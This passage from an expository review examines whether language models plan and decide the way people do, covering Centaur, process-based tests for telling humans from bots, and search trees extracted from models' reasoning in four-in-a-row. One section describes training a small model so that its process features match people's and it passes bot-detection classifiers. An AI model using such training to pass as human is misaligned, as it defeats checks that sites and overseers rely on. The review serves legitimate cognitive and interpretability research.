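The planner therefore tends to switch to the right rocket, while a learner that only repeats rewarded actions stays with the left one. If the left rocket had gone to its usual planet and the player had found treasure, both would have stayed with it, so the test relies on the rare flights to distinguish them.

People do some of each. The standard analysis gives every rocket a blended value,

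$$Q(a)=\tau\,Q_{\text{plan}}(a)+(1-\tau)\,Q_{\text{habit}}(a),$$

and estimates the weight $\tau$ from a player's choices, along with a separate tendency to repeat the last choice whatever happened. If the treasure raises the left rocket's habit value from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves the right one at 0.5, the blended values are equal when $\tau$ is about 0.71. Above that, planning wins and the player leans towards switching.

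A high $\tau$ is good evidence against simple repetition but much weaker evidence of search. A player could make choices that look a lot like planning without using any values, by staying after treasure by the usual route or junk by the rare route and switching otherwise. Stored predictions of where each rocket tends to go (the successor representation of the previous section) also give 0.53 and 0.57, because the odds of where each rocket goes never change. The task has only two rockets and one flight to think through, so it cannot show how deep a player searches or which branches it prunes.

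### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to match human choices is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in words. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, report that the collection contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, and training scored the model only on its predictions of that person's responses.

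Researchers measure the fit by the average negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t\mid x_t),$$

where $a_t$ is what the person chose at decision $t$ and $x_t$ is everything the model had read by then. Lower is better, and guessing between two options gives $\log 2\approx0.693$. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a two-step task with magic carpets in place of rockets, a story it had not met in training. According to Da Pelo and colleagues, Centaur scored 0.51, the original Llama 0.63, and the standard mixture of planning and habit 0.61. In other words, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 60%, against 53% and 54% for the others. The standard model had to carry its parameters over from the rocket version. A simplified version of it, fitted to some participants and tested on others, reaches about 0.59, which is still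 worse than Centaur.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than playing the whole task as a person would, because each prediction starts from that person's actual history. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play the task by itself and estimated $\tau$ from its choices. Across many simulated players, the estimates varied as they do among people, with some players mostly planning, some mostly repeating rewarded choices and others in between. This is the best evidence from the two-step task that a model resembles people. It shows that the standard analysis sorts Centaur's choices as it sorts people's, so the evidence has the same limits as that analysis. Centaur's training data also included people playing the rocket version of the task.

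Binz and colleagues also examined response times. People took longer to respond when Centaur spread its probability more evenly over the options. A statistical model using that uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variance in their response times, compared with 75% using Llama's uncertainty. Da Pelo and colleagues object that the uncertainty is just a function of the predicted choice probabilities, so a model that predicts choices well will predict response times too. Centaur takes no longer to make a hard choice than an easy one. The result is useful for predicting people, but it isn't evidence of how Centaur makes choices.

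### What a good fit leaves open

Da Pelo and colleagues use the term *ascription fallacy* for inferring that a model computes as people do because it chooses as they do. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to Centaur. A theory of human memory rules out some results, such as memories that become easier to retrieve the longer one waits. Nothing in Centaur rules them out, and the same training would probably fit such data just as well. If so, Centaur's success with real data is little evidence for a human mechanism over any other. Orr and colleagues also point out that people did many of the original experiments on a screen, with images and time limits, while Centaur reads a description. Nobody had tested whether people choose the same way when given the text versions.

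Binz and colleagues have moderated their claim. According to Orr and colleagues, the preprint presented Centaur as the first unified model of human cognition. The *Nature* version uses that phrase only in its conclusion, and not as a strong claim.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to demonstrate the fallacy. They gave the two-step task to five models that had no special training on Psych-101 and compared their answers with 300 human decisions. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 about 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 0.58. All five beat the published scores for Llama 3.1 and the standard cognitive model, and Maverick's score was not significantly worse than Centaur's.

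However, on each decision these models could retrieve a file describing the current trial, which listed whether each alien would hand over treasure. Human players could not see that before choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the outcomes from the file, Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the score for guessing. Da Pelo and colleagues also estimated probabilities by asking each question 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues read them directly from the network. So the experiment does not show that untuned models match Centaur when they have the same information. If anything, it unintentionally supports the argument, because a system that reads the answers from a file got a respectable human-likeness score.

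Their other evidence is a checklist of what people are thought to need for the two-step task. Centaur gets credit for keeping the first choice available until the reward arrives. It gets none for updating values after each trial, combining the rockets' probabilities with the planets' values, or having a limited memory, and it scores 0.17 out of 1 for structure. It gets zero for planning because it computes a choice in a single forward pass with no explicit table of where the rockets go. But Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a single forward pass of a chess network, so someone would have to examine Centaur's activations, not just its architecture, to tell whether it plans.

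Binz and colleagues did use Centaur's activations to predict brain activity that others had recorded during the two-step task, with correlations of up to about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues responded by asking general-purpose models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions, and the best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with human recordings. The two figures measure different things, and the models had also seen an example of a typical profile in their instructions. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that part of the agreement may come from reproducing that example. Their result still suggests that a correlation across brain regions can be easy to get.

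A more specific worry is that Centaur predicts people's behavior without using the problem they were solving. Other researchers found that it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the list of past choices, though each group tested only four experiments. Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on 14 smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. In 27 experiments, they replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of the information they had learned and performed below chance. They were evidently using the content of the task, and Centaur probably does too.

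Oh and Gobet also found that size hardly matters for familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. On experiments outside the collection, larger models did clearly better, but only three of the 14 specially trained models beat the best model without that training. They recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, and therefore how much a theory could improve, but don't regard them as theories of how people choose. That seems right, because when a small network and one a hundred times larger fit people equally well, the fit doesn't show which of them, if either, works the way people do.

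### A Turing test for process

If matching answers is too easy, researchers can instead compare how people and models arrive at them. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) built a battery of 30 tasks for this purpose in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. One is an image CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and the other 29 come from psychology. These include memory tests, gambling games and a version of Mouselab, in which people reveal rewards before choosing a path. Each task has at most ten trials and takes under a minute.

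Rmus and colleagues recruited 100 people and kept data from 97. They also collected 50 runs from each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models used the same web pages as the people, but they received screenshots and replied with instructions for a program that clicked for them. For each task, the researchers recorded a single performance score and a set of process features, 129 in total. In a gambling game with four decks of cards, for example, the score is the money won, and the features include how often a player stays with a deck after winning and leaves it after losing.

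On 13 of the 30 tasks, the scores of people and agents did not differ significantly. The researchers then trained a classifier for each task to tell the two apart. A classifier's AUC is the chance that it rates a random person as more human than a random agent run, so guessing would give 0.5. On the 13 matched tasks, the average AUC was 0.55 from scores alone and 0.88 from process features. On the other tasks, it was 0.80 from scores and 0.87 from process features.

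This is strong evidence that behavior can differ even when performance is equal. It is harder to tell how much of the difference lies in thinking. Some of the features describe movement, such as how smoothly the cursor travels or how precisely someone clicks, and a program that clicks at given coordinates will naturally differ from a hand. Other features measure performance in finer detail, such as accuracy on the first, middle and last items of a list. The agents also did badly on several tasks with moving images, which Rmus and colleagues attribute to the agents seeing only still frames.

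Mouselab is the task closest to plan search. Its features include how many distinct connections a player explores, what fraction of the map those connections cover, how often the player changes direction, and how much the player looks before the first move. Each could distinguish a broad search from a narrow one, or planning ahead from planning along the way. But the paper's text gives no separate results for these features, so we can't conclude anything specific about how these agents plan from the 0.88 figure.

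Three of the four authors work at a company, Roundtable Technologies, and the application they have in mind is telling people from bots online. The fourth, Thomas Griffiths of Princeton, also co-wrote the Centaur paper. These ties make independent replication more valuable than usual, though they are not a reason to dismiss the results.

### Training a model to look human

Rmus and colleagues then asked whether a model could learn to pass as human. They used three text-based tasks: the gambling game, a card-sorting task with a hidden rule that changes, and a task in which players turn over numbered tiles until they are ready to say which row has the higher average. On average, Claude's features were 1.65 standard deviations from people's, GPT-5's 1.36, Gemini's 1.07 and Centaur's 0.44. One classifier labeled 79% of Centaur's runs as human, but a second classifier in the appendix, which the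 researchers tested on a wider set of untuned models, labeled only 44% as human.

They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, in two ways. One version learned to predict each human choice. The other also had to match people's average process features, through an added penalty:

$$\text{loss}=\text{choice loss}+\lambda\sum_k w_k z_k^2,\qquad z_k=\frac{m_k-h_k}{s_k}$$

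Here $m_k$ is the model's value for feature $k$, $h_k$ and $s_k$ are the human mean and standard deviation, and $\lambda$ and $w_k$ set how much each part counts. If people stay with a winning deck 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a model that stays 90% of the time is 1.5 standard deviations above the human mean, and its penalty for that feature is 2.25 before weighting.

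| Average distance from people | Features used in training | Other features, same tasks | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on choices (1.5B) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Trained on choices and process (1.5B) | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

The penalty removed almost all of the distance from people on the features it included. About half of that distance returned on features of the same tasks that the penalty left out, and the advantage disappeared on different tasks. The gain on omitted features, shown in the middle column, is also less secure than it looks, because when Rmus and colleagues repeated the training with a 7-billion-parameter model, the process-trained version was further from people on those features, at 0.52 against 0.23.

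Developers can train a model to show a particular signature without giving it whatever produces that signature in people. This matters for every row of the table at the end of the previous section. For example, a habit of stopping the search after large losses would be more interesting in a model whose developers never trained it on the six-box task, and more interesting still if the same habit appeared in an unrelated problem.

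### Similar scores by different routes

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, break performance into parts instead of collecting features. In their task, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three light up red or green equally often. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, during which some are temporarily unavailable, then names the biased one and is scored only on that answer.

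An ideal player keeps a probability for each button and updates it by Bayes' rule. All four start at 25%. If button A shows red, its probability becomes

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+3\times0.5}=37.5\%,$$

and a second red takes it to about 52%. In this task the best policy turns out to be simple: keep pressing whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one, then name the most likely button at the end. That succeeds 67.8% of the time.

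Guiomar and colleagues separate gathering evidence from using it by letting the ideal player give the final answer from the evidence a player gathered. Any shortfall from 67.8% is the player's *sampling loss*. The further drop to the player's actual success is the *inference loss*. The 46 people who finished the experiment played 100 games each and succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best language model. They lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. Models using extended reasoning lost 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference. The total losses are similar, at 7.3 and 8.0 points, so success rates alone would not show that people lost more through inference and these models lost more through sampling.

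Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of behavior to every player. One parameter, $\beta$, describes memory: at zero the player weighs all the evidence equally, above zero old evidence fades, and below zero early evidence dominates. Another, $\kappa$, describes how decisively the player acts on the evidence at the end. With perfect memory and no favourite buttons, the chance of naming button $k$ is

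$$\pi_k=\frac{p_k^{\kappa}}{\sum_j p_j^{\kappa}},$$

where $p_k$ is its Bayesian probability. After two reds from button A, a player with $\kappa=1$ names it 52% of the time, and one with $\kappa=3$ about 92%.

Longer reasoning generally moved models towards the human range on these parameters. They weighted remembered evidence more evenly, gave more decisive final answers, and were less prone to pressing a button again just because they had pressed it before. Across the eight models that Guiomar and colleagues tested at both low and high effort, more reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 points but sampling loss by only 3.0. The models used evidence in a more human-like way and ended up with less inference loss than people, but they remained worse than people at choosing what to look at.

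How closely a model matches human behavior may also depend on its training. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues in which post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner, made models match human behavior less well. Centaur models, which were trained directly on human choices, still performed near chance on the button task, no better than comparable Llama models, and their fitted parameters were far from people's.

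Guiomar and colleagues could compare the fitted parameters with activations in one open model, gpt-oss-20b. In an example game where the evidence swung from button C to button A, the activations followed the evidence under high reasoning effort and stayed near C under low effort, as the fitted model predicted. They describe this result as correlational. The task is not a planning task in the sense used here, since a player who always presses the most likely button needs no search. The study is most useful as an example of how to compare algorithms when their scores agree.

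### From choices to an algorithm

Choices can rule out an algorithm more easily than they can confirm one. If a player reliably switches rockets after finding treasure by the rare route, it is doing more than repeating whatever was rewarded. If two players with the same information gather evidence differently, as people and reasoning models did with the buttons, they are following different policies. A match supports an algorithm only to the extent that the alternatives would have chosen differently. Centaur's good fit, for example, is evidence against random choice, but hardly any evidence against a network that has learned the statistics of human play without planning.

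Fitting rival models to the choices makes this more precise, but the winner of such a contest may just be the most flexible entrant. *Model recovery* is the check for that. The researcher simulates players who follow each candidate algorithm, giving them the same number of trials and the same amount of noise as the real ones. The next step is to fit every candidate to every simulated player and count how often the true one wins. Here is how that might turn out for the two-step task, with invented numbers:

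| Algorithm that produced the choices | "Planner" fits best | "Repeat rewards" fits best | "Stay-or-switch rule" fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Repeat rewards | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Stay-or-switch rule | 55% | 5% | 40% |

Suppose a language model plays and "planner" fits it best. If the three algorithms were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model is a planner is $80/(80+5+55)$, or 57%. The probability of "repeat rewards" is only 4%, but that of the stay-or-switch rule is still 39%. Collecting more choices might help, but it would be better to change the task so that the planner and the stay-or-switch rule disagree more, for example by announcing that the rockets have swapped destinations. A planner can use that information on the next flight, while the rule depends only on what happened on the last one.

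Parameter recovery, which Guiomar and colleagues report, is a different check. It tests whether the fitting procedure recovers the correct $\beta$ and $\kappa$ from data generated by their own model. A model can pass this check and still fit the choices of a player who used a different algorithm. Guiomar and colleagues also show that their model predicts held-out choices better than a baseline built from each player's own choice frequencies, which is a low bar. In a more demanding test, they show that games simulated from the model reproduce how players' choices follow the evidence.

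Researchers also need to consider more candidate algorithms for language models than for people. A model's training data may include papers about the two-step task that describe how a planner should behave, and the model may copy that behavior. A model may also find the answer in its context, as the models with the outcome file could. A comparison that included only planning and habit would classify both cases as whichever human strategy they resembled.

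## What do the search trees in written reasoning show?

A player's choices are usually consistent with several algorithms, so a record of what the player considered helps distinguish between them. People rarely produce such a record unless an experimenter asks them to think aloud, but reasoning models write one before nearly every answer. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) describes these traces as linearised search trees. If that is right, researchers can rebuild the tree from the text and compare it with the move the model then made.

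In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted search trees from what language models wrote while playing four-in-a-row. They concluded that language models write out future moves but choose as if they had looked only one step ahead. Their study is probably the most direct comparison yet between human and model plan search.

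### From text to tree

The researchers entered 27 models in a tournament. Each pair played four games, taking turns to go first, which made 1,404 games. On every turn a model received the rules, the board in a compact text notation and its colour, and answered with the row and column of its move. Thirteen of the entrants, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed at most a summary of their reasoning. The other 14, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, showed all of it, and their games yielded 9,696 full traces. GPT-OSS-120B counts as two entrants because it played at both medium and high reasoning effort.

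GPT-5 then read each trace and listed the moves the model had explicitly considered. Suppose a model playing White writes that it could play at (2,4) (row 2, column 4), that Black might answer at (1,3) or (2,2), and that White could play at (0,3) instead. The tree has two first moves, (2,4) and (0,3), with two replies beneath (2,4) and none beneath (0,3), so its breadth and depth are both two.

A simpler program that only picks out coordinates overcounts the moves a model considers, because models also name squares when describing the board, as in "White has a piece at (1,3)." When Chen and colleagues wrote such a program, it found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human reader found 6.3 considered moves.

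To check GPT-5's work, a person built trees by hand for 140 traces, ten from each model. The researchers scored each pair of trees by

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{edits needed to turn one tree into the other}}{\text{size of the larger tree}}$$

and the average was 0.956. GPT-5 got the depth right in 98.6% of traces, the breadth in 87.9% and the entire tree in 75.0%. When it got a tree wrong, the typical error was a single node. It did somewhat worse further down, recovering 97.3% of the first moves but 83.7% of the nodes four plies deep. However, it added about as many false nodes as it missed, so the extraction is unlikely to have made the trees look shallower than the text.

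### Broad and shallow trees

The trees were shallow, with each model's average maximum depth falling between 1.00 and 3.48 plies and a mean of 1.78 across models. Models with larger trees won more often, both overall and among models from the same developer. GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more games at high effort than at medium effort.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the benefit came from breadth or depth by predicting each model's win rate from both at once. Breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025), but depth was not (p = 0.82). A modest benefit from depth would be hard to detect in this data, because there were only 14 models, those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, and few searched deeply at all. Comparing models also doesn't show what would happen if one of them searched deeper. Breadth may be a result of a model's strength rather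 than a cause, since stronger models may simply notice more good moves.

The paper contrasts the language models' 1.78 plies with the 4 to 6 plies that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated for people. But the human figure comes from a fitted program, whose random stopping inflates it, and not from reading people's search trees. The figure for language models is the length of the longest line they wrote down. A person estimated to look five plies ahead might mention only two if asked to think aloud, and a model might compute further ahead than it writes.

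Researchers could make the comparison fairer by fitting the human program to the language models' moves. They could also extract trees from what people say when they think aloud, which may not need a new experiment because Li, Lin and Ma have already recorded people thinking aloud in this game.

The choice of human comparison group matters too. Chen and colleagues picked four-in-a-row partly because models are unlikely to have read much about it, unlike chess. That makes the models more like newcomers than experienced players, and Collins and colleagues found that a one-step model predicts newcomers' moves in unfamiliar games better than a deep one. So shallow, myopic play might be what a human-like player would do here. (By the fitted measure, though, people already searched deeper than that in their first session of four-in-a-row.)

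The paper also overstates the contrast between people, whose expertise it attributes mainly to deeper search, and models, which improve through broader search. In van Opheusden and colleagues' own breakdown, overlooking fewer features helped players slightly more than planning deeper did, and considering more first moves is also a way to overlook less.

### Four ways to turn a tree into a move

The moves a model wrote down don't show how it chose between them, so Chen and colleagues compared four rules for choosing a move from the tree. All four use the same kind of heuristic value, $h(s)$, adapted from the human program, but they differ in which positions they evaluate and how they use the results.

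The *no-tree* model ignores the trace. It gives every legal first move the heuristic value of the position $s_i$ it leads to:

$$V(s_i)=h(s_i)\quad\text{for every legal move } i.$$

The *myopic* model uses the same formula but considers only the first moves that appear in the trace. It ignores everything written beneath them.

The *full-tree* model evaluates the positions at the ends of the written lines and passes those values up the tree:

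$$V(s)=\begin{cases}h(s) & \text{if nothing is written beneath } s\\ \max_{s'}V(s') & \text{if the player is to move}\\ \min_{s'}V(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$$

The *discount* model mixes the two, using a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At a position where the opponent is to move, it has

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min_{s'}V(s'),$$

with a maximum instead of a minimum where the player is to move. If $\gamma=0$, this is the myopic model, and if $\gamma=1$, it is the full-tree model.

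Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trace covers two moves, A and B. The position is worth 3 right after A and 2 right after B. The trace also includes two replies to each move, which leave the player with −4 or 1 after A and with 1 or 2 after B.

A myopic player takes A, because 3 is more than 2. Full backup assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, so A is worth −4, B is worth 1, and the player takes B. For the discount model,

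$$V(A)=3(1-\gamma)-4\gamma=3-7\gamma,\qquad V(B)=2(1-\gamma)+\gamma=2-\gamma.$$

These are equal when $\gamma=1/6$. The model gives A the higher value when $\gamma$ is smaller, and B when it is larger. To see what the no-tree model would do, suppose there is also a legal move C, with an immediate value of 4, that the trace never mentions.

| Choice model | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Prefers |
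|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-tree | 3 | 2 | 4 | C |
| Myopic | 3 | 2 | not considered | A |
| Discount, γ = 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | not considered | A |
| Discount, γ = 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 | not considered | B |
| Full-tree | −4 | 1 | not considered | B |

Players don't always choose the move with the highest value, so each rule gives probabilities:

$$P(s_i)=\frac{e^{V(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{V(s_j)}}$$

In the example, the myopic model gives A a probability of 73%, while the full-tree model gives it less than 1%. The researchers fitted the weights in $h$ to each language model's moves and compared how well the four rules predicted those moves.

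### The myopic model fits best

The myopic model fitted better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough usable turns. (Llama-3.3-70B had fewer than 20.) On the 1,748 turns where exactly one of the two models predicted the move played, the myopic model was right on 1,236 and the full-tree model on 512. The full-tree model also did worse relative to the myopic one when the written search was deeper. In the discount model, the fitted $\gamma$ was near zero for every language model.

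All the models that used the tree also beat the no-tree model, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the trees carry information about the choice. But some of that advantage comes from the setup. They left out turns where the move played was missing from the tree, so the tree-based models always chose from a shorter list that included the right answer. On a board with 30 empty squares, a random guess is right 3% of the time, compared with 20% among five listed moves. This also helps explain why the tree helped less when the language models considered more moves. The trees still show that some language models seriously consider only a few squares, so most of their selection happens before any written comparison.

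Chen and colleagues used model recovery to check whether the fitting method would favor the myopic model whatever the language models did. They simulated choices from the full-tree and myopic models on each language model's real trees, then fitted both models to each set of simulated choices. For 12 of the 13 language models, the model that had generated the choices fit better in both cases. The exception was Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the least data, at 211 turns.

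To check whether the features, which came from research on people, might favour shallow search, they also replaced all but the centre feature with 14 simple counts of how many pieces each side has in every possible line of four. The myopic model again fitted every language model better than the full-tree model did. However, $\gamma$, previously zero for every language model, rose to 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort.

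The paper calls these values small, but in the example above each is enough to switch the choice from A to B. The 1/6 threshold is specific to that example and would be higher if the replies to A were less damaging. Later positions also lose influence quickly, because a position $d$ plies ahead at the end of a line gets a weight of $\gamma^{d-1}$. With $\gamma=0.44$, the opponent's reply gets 44% of the weight and a position four plies ahead gets about 9%. The next reply therefore affects the choice much more than later positions do, but the paper's summary that a language model in general "ignores deeper nodes entirely" is too strong for these three.

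### Could a player who looks ahead appear myopic?

Chen and colleagues list as limitations that they studied only one game and that a different way of valuing positions might describe the models better. The paper doesn't discuss other possible problems, the most serious of which is that the written trees are lopsided.

The 140 hand-annotated traces contain 800 first moves but only 186 replies to them, so at least three quarters of the first moves have no reply written down. The full-tree model values such a move before the opponent has replied and compares that with the value of other moves after a reply, which is unfair to the moves whose replies the language model examined.

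Suppose two moves both look worth 3. The language model works out the opponent's best reply to one, finds that the move is then worth only 1, and mentions the other without examining it. The full-tree model compares 1 with 3 and predicts that the language model will play the unexamined move. But the opponent can reply to that move too, so a sensible player might prefer the one it has checked. If language models tend to examine their favourite move most closely, the full-tree model will keep predicting the wrong move and will do worse as the trees get deeper, which is the pattern Chen and colleagues found.

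Model recovery can't detect this problem, because the simulated players follow the full-tree rule exactly, including its unfair comparisons. A better check would use only turns where the trace includes at least one reply to every candidate move, or correct for whose turn it is at the end of each line. The code and game logs are public, so anyone could try this.

Another problem is that $h(s)$ describes the position that would really result from a sequence of moves, and the language model may have imagined a different one. If it loses track of a piece three plies ahead and then backs up the value of the position it imagines, it is looking ahead badly, but in the fit this would look like ignoring the future. The researchers suggest a related explanation for myopia, which is that a model whose predictions get less reliable with depth may do well to give the deeper ones little weight. The notation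 could make the models' predictions less reliable, since they had to reconstruct a two-dimensional board from a line of letters and numbers, whereas people could see it.

Even the myopic model contains some foresight. Suppose the opponent has three in a row with the fourth square open. A player might reason, "If I don't block, they will win next turn," which is a search two plies deep. The myopic model makes the same choice because it gives the opponent's open three a large negative value. The two approaches agree in many such positions, so telling them apart depends heavily on the turns where they differ.

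The full-tree model alone predicted 512 of those turns. The myopic model may describe the average turn while the language models search deeper on some turns, perhaps when a sequence of forced moves is easy to follow. The 512 turns would be the place to look for deeper search, though some of them will be luck, because each imperfect model is sometimes right by chance.

### Deleting parts of a trace

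A good fit doesn't show whether the trace influenced the decision. Chen and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of traces and asking the same model to choose again.

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of every trace by its purpose: describing the board, analysing a particular first move, comparing several moves, announcing the decision, or making a general remark. It also noted every future move in the paragraph and how many plies ahead it was. In a check on 150 paragraphs, it found 98.2% of the moves that a person had found, and gave 97.2% of those the same depth as the person did.

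The researchers then put the edited trace back into the model as if the model had just written it, marked the reasoning as finished, and had the model answer immediately. They limited it to 64 more tokens so that it had no room to redo the analysis in words. They always deleted the paragraphs announcing the decision, since otherwise the model could repeat it.

Deleting everything about the chosen move, in addition to the announcement, changed the final move in 32.0% to 60.2% of cases across the three models tested. Restoring only the paragraphs that mention the model's own first moves, but no replies, reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring deeper content made little further difference. For comparison, in an earlier version of the paper that covered only Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, deleting just the announcement changed 2.1% of moves. Deleting both the announcement and the largest branch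 for a move the model had not chosen changed 1.2%.

This is good evidence that written reasoning affects the choice, because deleting the chosen branch had more effect on the move than deleting another branch. Even without the chosen branch, the model made the same move 40% to 68% of the time, so the board and the rest of the trace were enough for it to arrive at those moves.

The claim that *deeper* reasoning has almost no effect is harder to establish this way. Suppose a model works through three replies to (1,4) and then writes, "So (1,4) looks strongest." That last paragraph names only a first move, so it counts as one-step content. Restoring it gives the model the conclusion of its deeper search without the search itself, so the model tends to choose the same move. The paper does not raise this objection, but its labels could be used to test it, because they distinguish a paragraph that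 proposes a move from one that gives a verdict on it. Restoring the proposals without the verdicts would show how much the verdicts matter.

Oddly, the restoration rule also appears to leave out the paragraphs where look-ahead is most explicit, such as one saying "if I play (1,4), they play (2,5)". In the current version, the next step restores paragraphs that mention *only* the opponent's replies. These paragraphs mention both sides' moves, so they seem to stay deleted throughout. The model can evidently reach the same move without them once it has the one-step paragraphs. But the small effect of restoring the deeper content is little evidence of how much they matter, because they weren't restored.

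Deleting the text beneath the *chosen* move may also be the wrong test of look-ahead. In the earlier example, A looks better than B until the player notices the reply that leaves −4. That reply is the reason to play B, but it is written beneath A, so deleting all the analysis beneath B could leave the choice unchanged. Deleting the whole branch for A wouldn't change the choice either, because that removes the suggestion to play A along with the argument against it. An informative test would delete only the bad reply and keep A as an option. If the model then switched to A, the deeper analysis must have affected its choice. Chen and colleagues do not report this test.

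A further difficulty with deletion is that it produces traces the model would not have written, with gaps in the argument. *Thought Anchors* (2025) offers an alternative: have the model rewrite a sentence and everything after it, then see what changes. To find out whether a sentence $S$ leads to some later sentence $F$, it estimates

$$\text{importance}(S\to F)=P(F\text{ appears}\mid S\text{ stays})-P(F\text{ appears}\mid S\text{ changes}).$$

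A later sentence counts as a match for $F$ if the two score above 0.8 on a measure of similarity in meaning. If a verdict appears in 90% of the continuations when a particular reply stays in the text, and in 30% when the model writes something different in its place, the reply's importance to the verdict is 0.6. In four-in-a-row, this measure could show whether deeper moves affect the verdict and the verdict then affects the choice. The deletion experiment measures only the effect on the final move, so it would miss the effect of deeper moves on the verdict.

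### Why might models ignore what they write?

Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations, which could all be partly true. Models may be bad at passing values up a tree whose parts are scattered over thousands of words. They may choose by a different rule, such as responding to the most obvious threat. Or they may have learned not to rely on their predictions about distant positions.

These explanations suggest different ways to improve the models. If the difficulty is in collecting scattered values, a summary table of the lines considered so far should help. If the predictions are unreliable, showing the true board after each imagined move should help more. Chen and colleagues conclude more generally that longer traces won't be enough and that training may need to reward models for using what they find. They also warn against treating a trace as a transparent record of how a model decided.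 That warning holds even if some language models do use deeper search, because the choices did not match the written trees on many turns.

### Other games and other training

No one seems to have repeated the full analysis in another game, and the closest studies address only part of the question. *Why Reasoning Fails To Plan* (2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning leads language-model agents to follow a greedy policy, which works over short horizons but fails when early actions have delayed consequences. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that models plan short-sightedly, but it concerns agents acting over many steps, not how a single choice follows from a written tree. Xu et al. (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, also describe models' precise planning as myopic, but they measured what internal activations reveal about later text.

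Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to solve completely. They used reinforcement learning to train three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) to write out their reasoning and then give the best move. The trained models found the best move between 27% and 76% of the time, depending on the model and the setup, compared with at most 8% for untrained models using the same answer format. In some traces, however, the models worked through future moves from a wrong description of the board and still gave the best move, so the written look-ahead can hardly have justified it.

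Other results suggest that these models were not searching. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board was shown as a text diagram instead of described in words. When Nagar and Tan rotated or reflected a board, which changes nothing about the game, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. A player that searches could also fail this last test when several moves are equally good, because it might pick a different one each time.

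Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the models to make better use of facts already stated in the prompt, such as whose turn it is. Their analysis of the activations partly supports this. Information about how far the game had progressed became much more prominent during training, while information about the strategic situation remained weak. But weak information can still affect a choice. These models are also far smaller than those in the four-in-a-row tournament.

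Chess provides some evidence that the link between a model's written reasoning and its choice depends on training. In *Reasoning Through Chess*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One learned to name the best move immediately, and the other learned to write the best line of play, four to six plies long, followed by how much that line would gain. After reinforcement learning, both were about equally strong, but the version trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that was inconsistent with the move it played, while the version trained on lines did not.

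If this holds for other models, the gap between trees and choices in four-in-a-row may come from how developers trained those models rather than from a limit on what language models can do. However, a move that is consistent with the written line wasn't necessarily caused by it, because a model could choose its move first and then write a line that fits.

Reading descriptions of a search procedure may not be enough for a model to learn it. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also wrote a program that turned real tree searches into prose, including the pruned branches and the values passed up the tree. Models trained on these texts did worse than models trained on selected answers from another language model. The researchers think the prose contained too much repetitive phrasing and too few informative moves.

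Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had more success by making value backup part of the training process. Their model, QUEEN, combines a small language model with a network from the chess engine Leela. In each round of training:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It separately explains the position that each of those moves leads to.
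3. Another language model merges the three explanations into a new explanation of the original position, including why one move is best and the others are worse.
4. The researchers train QUEEN to write the merged explanation directly.

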